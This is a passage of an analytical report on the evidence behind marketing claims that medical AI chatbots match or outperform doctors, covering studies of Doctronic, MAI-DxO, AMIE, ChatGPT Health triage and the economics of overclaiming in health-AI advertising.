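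These ratings also have weaknesses. K Health paid for the study, and its employees carried out the reviews knowing which recommendations came from the AI. The sample included only types of symptoms on which earlier work had found the AI accurate. It also left out 133 visits in which the software gave no advice because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed emergency care. Doctors did better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call, and an AI used alone would have to handle those changes.

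Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data and wrote that the true effect on patients was uncertain. On the day the study appeared, Pennic (2025) covered it under the headline *K Health + Cedars Sinai Study Reveals AI Outperforms Doctors in Medical Accuracy*. The study's reviewers had rated the quality of recommendations, but nobody had established what was wrong with each patient.

### What 500 visits can reveal about rare harm

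Hayat and colleagues found no hallucinations in the 500 visits, meaning that the patient's chat supported every diagnosis and treatment plan. Zero in 500 does not prove safety, but statisticians have a simple way to check which hallucination rates it rules out.

If errors occur independently with probability *p* per visit, the chance of seeing none in *n* visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 500 visits, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one error, so 0.6% is the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. Here it is 3/500, or 6,000 errors per million visits.

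The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but this study can't rule out several thousand errors per million. The preprint itself gives a slightly higher limit of 0.7%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 visits in a row without an error.

Hallucinations are also only one kind of error. An AI can give dangerous advice that fits everything the patient typed, for instance because it didn't ask about a key symptom. The preprint states that the AI's notes "never introduced a potentially harmful error", but only about the pairs the physician reviewed. With 97 pairs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of such errors, or 31,000 per million such pairs.

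The K Health reviewers judged 2.8% of that system's plans potentially harmful. At the same rate, Doctronic's 500 visits would have included about 14 such plans. The systems differ, and Doctronic's may be safer. But the K Health reviewers also found potential harm in ordinary doctors' work, so Doctronic's count of zero may partly reflect how few cases a human checked. Neither study followed patients afterwards, so neither could count actual harm.

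### From the preprint to the website

Some of the overstatement is already in the preprint. Hayat and colleagues write in the discussion that Doctronic can generate "an accurate diagnosis and a safe treatment plan in virtually all cases", then write in the limitations section that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". The two statements can't both be right, and the first is much easier to turn into an advertisement.

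Academic papers often do the same. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies of multimodal medical AI, which makes predictions from several kinds of data, such as a scan combined with blood tests. Eighty-one came from an earlier review. The other 96 were a random sample, weighted to represent all 926 papers that a search found from January 2025 to September 2026. For each study, Feng recorded the strongest claim in the abstract or conclusion and the evidence behind it.

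An estimated 88% of the recent studies claimed that the AI could be clinically useful or would improve care, not just that it predicted well. Such a claim needs a test of decision utility (whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm) and a prospective evaluation, in which the AI makes predictions about new patients as they arrive. About 76% of the studies had neither, and none of the 177 had a prospective evaluation. Of the studies with neither, 86% claimed clinical value, about the same share as in the whole group.

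Most of these claims were cautious, and Feng's count includes statements that a model "may" help. Only about 14% of the recent studies stated outright that the AI would improve care or outcomes. One person did most of the coding, but a second reviewer recoded a fifth of the studies without seeing the original answers and mostly agreed. The audit did not cover consumer chatbots. It suggests researchers overstate results even without a product to advertise, so a marketing department may receive a claim that is already too strong.

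Doctronic's public account of its results claimed more than the preprint and changed several details. The account, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025), is an article on the company's website, last updated in July 2026.

| In the preprint | In the company's article |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, including advanced practice providers | "Board-certified physicians" |
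| The top diagnosis matched in 81% of visits | "Primary diagnosis accuracy reached 81%" |
| One physician, who could recognize the AI's notes | "A team of blinded evaluators" |
| One of eight authors also works at the University of California San Francisco | "Researchers from the University of California San Francisco" |

The change from agreement to accuracy matters most, because a reader can't recover the original meaning without opening the preprint. The statement about blinding is wrong for the human review. The article is milder than the preprint in one place, where it describes "additional insights" from the AI, while the preprint reports that the AI's reasoning was rated superior in 36.1% of the reviewed pairs.

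The slogan omits the AI judge and the order of the visits, and "of the time" presents results from one week in March 2025 as a general rate. "Match" is also stronger than "compatible". According to the company's article, the AI and the clinicians did not have to prescribe identical medications, but someone who reads only the slogan could easily assume that they did. Doctronic also cited the preprint when applying for its prescription pilot in Utah, according to Telecare Aware's *‘AI doctor’ Doctronic raises $40M Series B, but faces controversy*.

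### Doctronic's side

Much of this criticism is possible only because Doctronic published the judge's instructions, sample notes and the study authors' financial interest. Many sellers in the audits of websites and app stores offered no study. Hayat and colleagues also name their study's main weaknesses, and recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI's note and following patients after the visit. Doctronic repeats several of these limitations in its article, including that agreement doesn't prove the AI is right and that the doctors saw its notes first.

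The warning beside the slogan, to use the AI together with licensed doctors, fits the study well because every patient in it saw a clinician. But the same sentence of the warning also describes the AI as "highly accurate". The study did not measure accuracy, and the terms of service disclaim responsibility for it.

Doctronic could have advertised the result truthfully: "In 500 video visits, another AI judged 99.2% of our AI's treatment plans compatible with those of clinicians who had first received our AI's notes."

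## How good is the advice when patients use it?

Every patient in Doctronic's study saw a clinician after using the AI. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't see one, so their results depend on what they type, whether they understand the reply and what they do next. AI has outperformed doctors in several tests that involved no patients, but its results have been much weaker when members of the public used it. The best trial of public use tested models that are now old.

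### Microsoft's difficult cases

Microsoft announced MAI-DxO in 2025 as a path to "medical superintelligence". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic challenges. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The AI or doctor then asks questions and orders tests, and an LLM with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If the file lacks a result, this LLM makes up a plausible one. Another LLM judges the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

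MAI-DxO prompts an existing LLM to play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as arguing against the leading diagnosis or looking for cheaper tests. Nori and colleagues mainly ran it on OpenAI's o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 without MAI-DxO | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, a low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
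| o3 with MAI-DxO, the most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 83% that Fox News reported in 2026 falls between the figures for the two settings. Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, and MAI-DxO's biggest contribution was cutting the cost by more than two-thirds.

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The best of them got 41% of the cases right. They could not use search engines, LLMs or other online sources, because they might have found the published cases. In practice, they would have looked things up and sent many of these patients to a specialist.

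They also attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI attempted all 304. But this doesn't explain the gap, because the AI did at least as well on the newest cases. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so the AI is unlikely to have memorized their answers.

The result is strong evidence that AI can diagnose rare, difficult cases better than a generalist working alone from memory, but much weaker evidence of how well it diagnoses ordinary symptoms. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. The LLM that supplied the information also answered in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

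### Simulated patients and real records

In June 2026, *Nature* published studies of two other systems, MIRA and AMIE. Jakob Kather's team at TU Dresden in Germany developed MIRA, which works inside a simulated hospital record system. It interviews the patient, orders tests and plans treatment. According to Nature Asia, the patient is another AI that answers from the notes of a real emergency case. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) reports that MIRA diagnosed these cases more accurately than physicians did.

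The journal also published its reviewers' comments, which show how much such a comparison depends on which doctors take part and how answers are scored. Kather's first draft compared the AI with six doctors, four of them residents still training in their specialty. On one measure of prescribing, the AI scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1%. A reviewer pointed out that the AI had been instructed to list every drug, while a doctor who wrote "continue home meds" got no credit.

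*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that the comparison in the final study included four board-certified physicians. The paper also tested a later version, MIRA-v2, on 546 hospital admissions covering 12 diseases, and its accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 91.7% depending on the LLM it used. These scores are impressive, but every patient was ill enough for a hospital to admit them, and a person at home doesn't yet know whether they are that ill.

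Google's AMIE produced more accurate treatment and testing plans than doctors, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that both systems were tested on simulated patients who communicated only by text. The doctors therefore couldn't examine the patients or hear their breathing.

Google researchers announced another result with simulated patients in August 2026. They had trained an AI on conversations in which some "patients" exaggerated their symptoms or ignored its advice. It reached 88% diagnostic accuracy and missed 31% fewer warning signs than before the training. A post on X cited these figures as evidence that doctors were "officially cooked". Black Dot Research's *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026) confirmed the figures but rated the claim false,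 because nobody had tested the system on real patients.

AI has also done well with the records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that a model diagnosed emergency patients at Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston, more accurately than two experienced physicians who had the same records. Nobody had simplified these records for the test, so this is better evidence than a written case. But hospital staff had already spoken to the patients and written down what seemed important, whereas a chatbot user has to work out alone what to mention.

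Whether an AI outperforms doctors can also depend on which doctors it is compared with. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compared nine AI agents with four emergency physicians from a hospital in China, using records of real patients with chest pain. The best AI missed 22.4% of dangerous conditions. Two physicians missed about 26% and a third missed half, although they did not all work on the same cases. Depending on which of these physicians it chose for comparison, a company could accurately advertise that its AI misses slightly fewer dangerous conditions than a doctor, or fewer than half as many.

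### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to test whether ordinary people benefit from this ability (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

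Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 answers.

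The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, who used their usual sources, did about as well as the LLM users at choosing an action and better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies that slightly under half of their answers included one.

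The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The advice was worse partly because people left out important facts. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

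Two people given a scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned the key fact that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. A good doctor would have asked the second person whether the headache had started suddenly.

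Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many participants failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones. A list of possibilities is useful to a doctor who can rule some out, but a patient may not know how.

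The trial has limits. Someone with a real emergency might take more care over the conversation, or be too frightened to describe the symptoms well. The participants were also given a written account of their symptoms, while real patients have to find their own words.

The study's biggest limitation is that its data date from August to October 2024, so the scores describe models that are several generations old. Newer models may get more of the facts by asking better questions, and may recommend one action more clearly. A similar trial with current models would show how much of the gap remains.

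The trial's findings about testing methods may stay relevant longer than its scores. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the best action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than the real people did. Their results also only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. That is a reason for caution about the 2026 results with simulated patients, although newer simulations may be more realistic.

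### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health two to four days after its launch in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as laboratory results and one without.

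They then varied four details, each with two options: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the message included a remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. That made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses in total. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was, and for half the vignettes they accepted only one answer.

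| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that made headlines. It comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma.

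During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Combining these with the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither measures how often the product misses emergencies in general. One reviewer also objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations barely changed the advice.

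The asthma errors are still worrying. In one version, a 36-year-old had low oxygen levels and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition but underestimated its urgency and did not tell the patient to go to the emergency room.

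The 65% over-triage rate comes from four scenarios. In these, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95% of responses when the message contained no measurements and in 34% when it did. None of these patients were told to go to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew. A typical error was to recommend an appointment for someone who only needed rest, which wastes time and money but is much less dangerous than missing an emergency.

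Race, gender and obstacles to care made no statistically significant difference. But in borderline cases, adding a remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms, increased how often the advice changed, from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses.

The team also tested whether messages about suicidal thoughts triggered a banner with a crisis line. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. One scenario triggered it in all 16 responses without measurements and in none of the 16 with them, so users can't rely on the banner to appear. In Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author says that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published numbers only weakly support that. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not.

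The advice could be sound even when the banner was missing. In the psychiatric cases with one correct answer, only one of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. But chatbots may give no warning when they make this mistake. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency, all with high self-rated confidence. The chatbots also rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of all answers with a rating, so the ratings were nearly useless for spotting errors.

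### Did the test format cause the errors?

In the Mount Sinai study, researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that it designed the product for longer conversations, in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

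Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real patients, because patients send vaguer messages than the clear, complete ones used in the study. But a real patient can also answer a question that fills in a missing fact, so this argument doesn't settle whether it would do better.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format by running the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the message and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. One of them, Enrico Coiera, had criticized Babylon's study in 2018. The results below are for the four vignettes behind the 52% figure.

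| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | The model's own words | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | The model's own words | 50.0% |

Letting the models answer freely made the measured rate worse, but every free-text answer counted as under-triage still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many told the patient when to go to the emergency room instead. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids involved) immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. Many doctors would probably consider that sensible, but the LLM judges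 often scored it as not urgent enough.

The format had the opposite effect in the same team's earlier experiment, which used a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The team first concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but withdrew that claim after the larger experiment.

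OpenAI is therefore right that the format can change the result a great deal. This undermines the 52% as a general error rate, but it isn't evidence that the true rate is low. None of the formats let a model ask a question and revise its advice based on the answer, so they don't show how well it would do in a conversation. In every format, most responses to the asthma case without measurements counted as under-triage. But the physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed that this patient had to go to the emergency room, so doctors may not agree that the advice was wrong.

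The result is also old. According to the researchers' log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini during the test, and OpenAI was using newer models by July.

### Answers from AI search

People can also get AI health advice from a search engine without deciding to consult a chatbot. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) audited several AI tools, including Google's AI Overview, which appears with ordinary search results, and OpenEvidence, which is popular with American clinicians. They compared the tools' answers with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question and have a reputation as the gold standard.

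The audit breaks each answer into single statements and scores the answer from 0 to 1. Precision, *P*, is the share of statements that the Cochrane review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall, *R*, is the share of the review's main conclusions that the answer includes. The final score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

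The tools in the audit had F1 scores between 0.36 and 0.52, even though they could have found the Cochrane reviews online, and some answers contradicted the reviews. For example, suppose an answer makes ten statements, of which the review supports six and contradicts one. Its precision is the share of statements supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it includes half of the review's conclusions, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.52.

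A true statement counts against a tool if the Cochrane review doesn't mention it, so these scores don't mean that half of what AI search tells people is false. The questions were also more like a researcher's than a worried parent's, and two medical experts agreed on only 69% of the labels used to calculate precision. The audit is good evidence that AI search can give an incomplete account of medical research, but it didn't test whether people make worse decisions after reading one.

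### A study with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) also tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston, recruiting 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments there. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician.

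A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if it seemed unsafe, but never had to. By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The same physician spoke to the patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if patients had acted on AMIE's advice alone.

Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis, which was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so anchoring may have raised these figures, as it may have in Doctronic's study. Reviewers who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more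 practical and better value for money.

This is encouraging for a tool that helps patients prepare for an appointment, and the clinicians said it helped them prepare too. The study is weak evidence for triage, because clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. It also left out pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made patients healthier.

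### Which claims the evidence supports

A company can fairly claim that the best AI systems diagnose many difficult written cases more accurately than generalist doctors who can't look anything up. That claim is most useful to clinicians, who can collect the facts, examine the patient and reject a bad suggestion. The company overclaims if its advertisement promises patients a better diagnosis than their doctor would give them.

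The best-supported use for patients is preparing for an appointment they have already booked. OpenAI describes a similar purpose for ChatGPT Health, but the evidence comes from AMIE, so OpenAI would need its own study to make the same claim.

The evidence is much weaker for products sold to help people decide whether they need a doctor. A seller could say that ChatGPT Health recognized four textbook emergencies every time in January 2026. To claim that its product helps people choose the right care, the seller would need a trial in which users of the current version make better choices than people with a search engine. The Oxford participants, who used older models, did not make better choices.

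## Why does it pay to claim too much?

A trial like that costs money, and its results might be disappointing. A seller who skips it can still advertise that its product helps people choose the right care, and most customers will never find out whether that is true.

### Advice that buyers can't judge

Medical advice is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Shoppers can inspect a shirt before buying it, and diners can judge a meal after eating it, but a patient whose appendix has been removed feels much the same whether or not it was diseased. Darby and Karni also pointed out that a business that both diagnoses a problem and sells the repair has a reason to exaggerate the problem.

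Suppose an app tells 100 people with sore throats to rest at home, and 95 of them would have recovered whatever they did (these numbers are invented). Those 95 will probably think the advice was good, even if the app gives everyone the same answer. The other five may blame the illness rather than the app. Good ratings would show that customers were satisfied, but they would be weak evidence that the app can tell a harmless sore throat from a dangerous one.

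Companies that sell whole-body scans directly to the public benefit from their customers' lack of information. *The rise of commodity care* (Neczypor, 2025) cites evidence that up to 32% of such scans in people without symptoms find something unexpected, while fewer than 2% detect a tumor. A customer who has surgery after a scan may never learn whether the surgery was necessary. Neczypor argues that this lack of information leaves customers vulnerable to emotional testimonials and selective medical messages.

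People choosing an AI doctor also have to rely on signals, such as a title or a percentage. Doctronic calls its product "The world's #1 AI Doctor" on its homepage, and its *Prescription refills* says that clinicians "agreed with" its treatment plans in 99.2% of cases, "with zero clinical hallucinations". In fact, an LLM judged the plans compatible, but a customer can't tell that from the percentage.

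A guarantee is usually a better signal, because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. Doctronic promises a refund to patients who pay cash for a visit with a human doctor and aren't "100% satisfied", according to its *Resource Center*. But the refund depends on satisfaction, and a patient can be satisfied with wrong advice. The AI chat is free, so the refund doesn't apply to it.

### How careful sellers lose

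George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how buyers' ignorance can drive good products out of a market. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The table applies his argument to two health apps, using invented numbers.

| Per user | Tested app | Untested app |
|---|---|---|
| What the app is worth to the user | $100 | $40 |
| What it costs the seller | $80 | $30 |
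| Profit if users can tell the apps apart and pay what each is worth | $20 | $10 |
| Profit if users can't tell them apart and pay $70 for either | −$10 | $40 |
| Profit after the tested app leaves and the price falls to $40 | – | $10 |

Users will pay $70, the average of $100 and $40, because they think they are equally likely to get either app. At that price, the tested app's seller loses $10 on every user and leaves the market. Users then realize that any app still on sale is untested, so they will pay only $40. The tested app has disappeared even though users valued it at $20 more than it cost to provide.

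The result depends on how many apps are tested. If two-thirds were tested, the average value would be $80, just enough to cover the cost of a tested app. A market can therefore survive some careless sellers if most are careful.

The tested app's seller could also advertise its results, but this works only if its rival can't make an equally convincing claim without testing. If the untested app's seller writes "95% accurate" on its website, a user who doesn't read the studies has no reason to prefer the app that really scored 95%. Overclaiming therefore hurts honest sellers as well as customers, because it makes the sellers' true claims less useful.

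Akerlof's argument fits small sellers better than large ones. If the extra $50 per user pays for a $5 million trial, the seller needs 100,000 users to cover it. A company with ten million users could run the same trial for 50 cents per user and easily make a profit at $70. Many AI doctors are also free, so their price can't fall. Their sellers still have little reason to pay for a trial if it doesn't attract more users.

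### The seller's calculation

A seller who cares only about money gains from overclaiming when

*added profit > (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + lost reputation*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the US, reports that it required the telemedicine company NextMed and its two principals to pay $150,000. Doctronic, which had nothing to do with that case, charges $39 for a visit with a human doctor. *Doctronic Acquires Virtual Pediatric Platform Summer Health to Expand AI Primary Care* (Pennic, 2026) gives the same price in July. At that price, the penalty equals the charge for about 3,850 visits.

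About 3,850 extra visits would bring in enough to cover the $150,000 penalty, even if it were certain. If the chance of a penalty were one in ten, the expected cost would be $15,000, the revenue from about 385 visits.

Revenue is not profit, however, and the profit depends heavily on how quickly the doctors work. Doctronic's doctors can see 15 or more patients an hour, compared with four in a traditional practice, according to TBPN Digest's *Doctronic raises $40M Series B for AI-native care platform* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Adam Oskowitz. (The same summary describes them as roughly ten times more efficient, although 15 is less than four times four.)

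At $39 a visit, a doctor who sees 15 patients an hour brings in $585, while one who sees four brings in $156. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, an invented figure, the company keeps $29 from each visit at the faster pace and $1.50 at the slower one. To cover a $150,000 penalty, it would need about 5,200 extra visits at the faster pace and 100,000 at the slower one. These figures leave out software, support and advertising costs. An AI that saves doctors time can be good for patients, but it also raises the profit on each customer attracted by an exaggerated advertisement.

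Lost reputation may cost the seller little, because customers who can't judge the advice rarely discover that it was bad. The inequality also leaves out harm to patients. A seller who cares only about money counts that harm only if it leads to a lawsuit, a penalty or lost customers, so overclaiming can be profitable even when the harm to patients far exceeds the seller's gain.

### Who pays whom

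The added profit comes from different people depending on how the company makes its money.

| Who pays | Example | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, for each visit or prescription | Doctronic | More free chats that lead to a paid service |
| Members or employers, every month | K Health, Doctronic's employer plans | More sign-ups and fewer cancellations |
| Drug companies, for advertising | OpenEvidence | More questions from doctors |
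| Patients who arrive through paid marketers | MEDVi | More advertisements that people click on |
| Clinics, for software | Dental AI companies | Evidence that the software raises the clinic's income |
| Investors | OpenEvidence, Doctronic | Fast growth |

Doctronic's *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense* advertises the company's AI as free forever, with "No catch". The free chat helps sell Doctronic's paid services. Patients must use it before they can see one of the company's doctors, and those who need a prescription or a referral can then pay $39 for a visit. In Utah, the company charges $4 when the AI renews a prescription itself, according to Lindell's *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills*. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, describes Doctronic in *Doctronic AI Triage Monetization* as more dependent on these one-off payments than K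 Health, which relies more on memberships and health systems.

This arrangement gives Doctronic a financial reason to send people to a doctor, as Darby and Karni would have predicted. That may waste some patients' money, but it is safer than telling them to stay at home. Doctronic's employer plans create the opposite incentive. Employers pay a monthly fee per employee for unlimited care, so each extra visit costs Doctronic money. Doctronic also promises employers "Fewer urgent care and ER visits". Neither incentive proves that the AI's advice changes, but the results of a test on one group of customers might not apply to the other.

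With subscriptions, the seller also profits from customers who forget to cancel. The FTC alleges that Hims & Hers, which sells prescription drugs online, automatically enrolled customers in recurring prescriptions (Perrone, 2026, *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*). The company disputes the FTC's claims.

### OpenEvidence and drug advertising

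OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions and links to the research behind its answers. Doctors use it for free, and drug companies pay to advertise to them. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* describes short video advertisements matched to the doctor's search. They appear while doctors wait about five seconds for an answer, and the company shows them on 5% of questions, according to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*.

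Sacra estimates that OpenEvidence was earning $300 million a year in annualized revenue in July 2026, up from $7.9 million at the end of 2024. The company reported 30 million questions and consultations in a month that spring. If 5% of those carried advertising, or about 18 million a year, and advertising brought in all the revenue, each of the 18 million was worth roughly $17, which suggests that advertisers place a high value on reaching a doctor who is about to choose a treatment.

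An investor in OpenEvidence told MedCity News that more questions mean more space to sell to advertisers (*Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?*, 2026). The company therefore benefits when doctors trust its product enough to use it often, whether or not the evidence justifies that trust. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says that the advertisement disappears once the answer is ready and that the two are always separate. Advertising could still affect a doctor's choice without changing the answer, which is presumably why drug companies pay for it.

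Advertising can also reward quality, because doctors can follow the links and would probably stop using a tool that was often wrong. The Miami Herald reports that studies of OpenEvidence, including one by Mayo Clinic researchers, have found its answers generally accurate, which is better support than many consumer products have. Advertising also isn't the only way to fund such a tool. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* notes that UpToDate, a rival reference service, doesn't accept targeted drug advertising. It also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini have been exploring advertising, which could bring the same incentives to products that patients use.

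### MEDVi and its affiliates

MEDVi sells weight-loss drugs and other medicines online. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, built it with AI tools and two full-time employees, and projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026. At that rate, it would take in $150,000 about every 44 minutes. Other firms supply the doctors and pharmacies, according to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026).

Some advertising for MEDVi, which isn't an AI doctor, showed doctors who apparently don't exist. Buntz searched Meta's public ad library on April 3, 2026, and found more than 5,000 active ads mentioning MEDVi, many under the names of apparently fabricated physicians. One was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", had a Facebook page categorized as an entertainment website and an address that does not seem to exist. MEDVi stated in small print on its website that people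 in its ads might be "actors or AI portraying doctors".

Gallagher said that "maybe 30%" of the advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers who are typically paid for each customer they bring in. An affiliate who invents a doctor for an ad can collect the payment immediately. Few customers know the affiliate's name, so their reputation hardly suffers, and the seller can blame the affiliate for the claim.

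In February 2026, the FDA sent MEDVi a warning letter about claims that falsely implied the agency had approved or evaluated the company's drugs. MEDVi replied that it had "never received a letter from the FDA" and that the website in question belonged to an affiliate marketing agency. Buntz points out that the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC". Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports that the company also said it had updated its marketing practices.

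Gallagher defends the business model as a "net positive for humanity" that has lowered drug prices and made care accessible from home. A customer who sees a fake doctor in an advertisement may well benefit from a cheaper drug, but MEDVi could offer the same drug at the same price without the fake doctor.

### Investors

Rapid growth can be worth far more to a company's owners than the profit from extra customers. Investors valued OpenEvidence at $3.5 billion in July 2025 and $12 billion in January 2026. By October 2026, its valuation was $15 billion (Stenlund, 2026, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*), about 50 times Sacra's estimate of the company's annual revenue.

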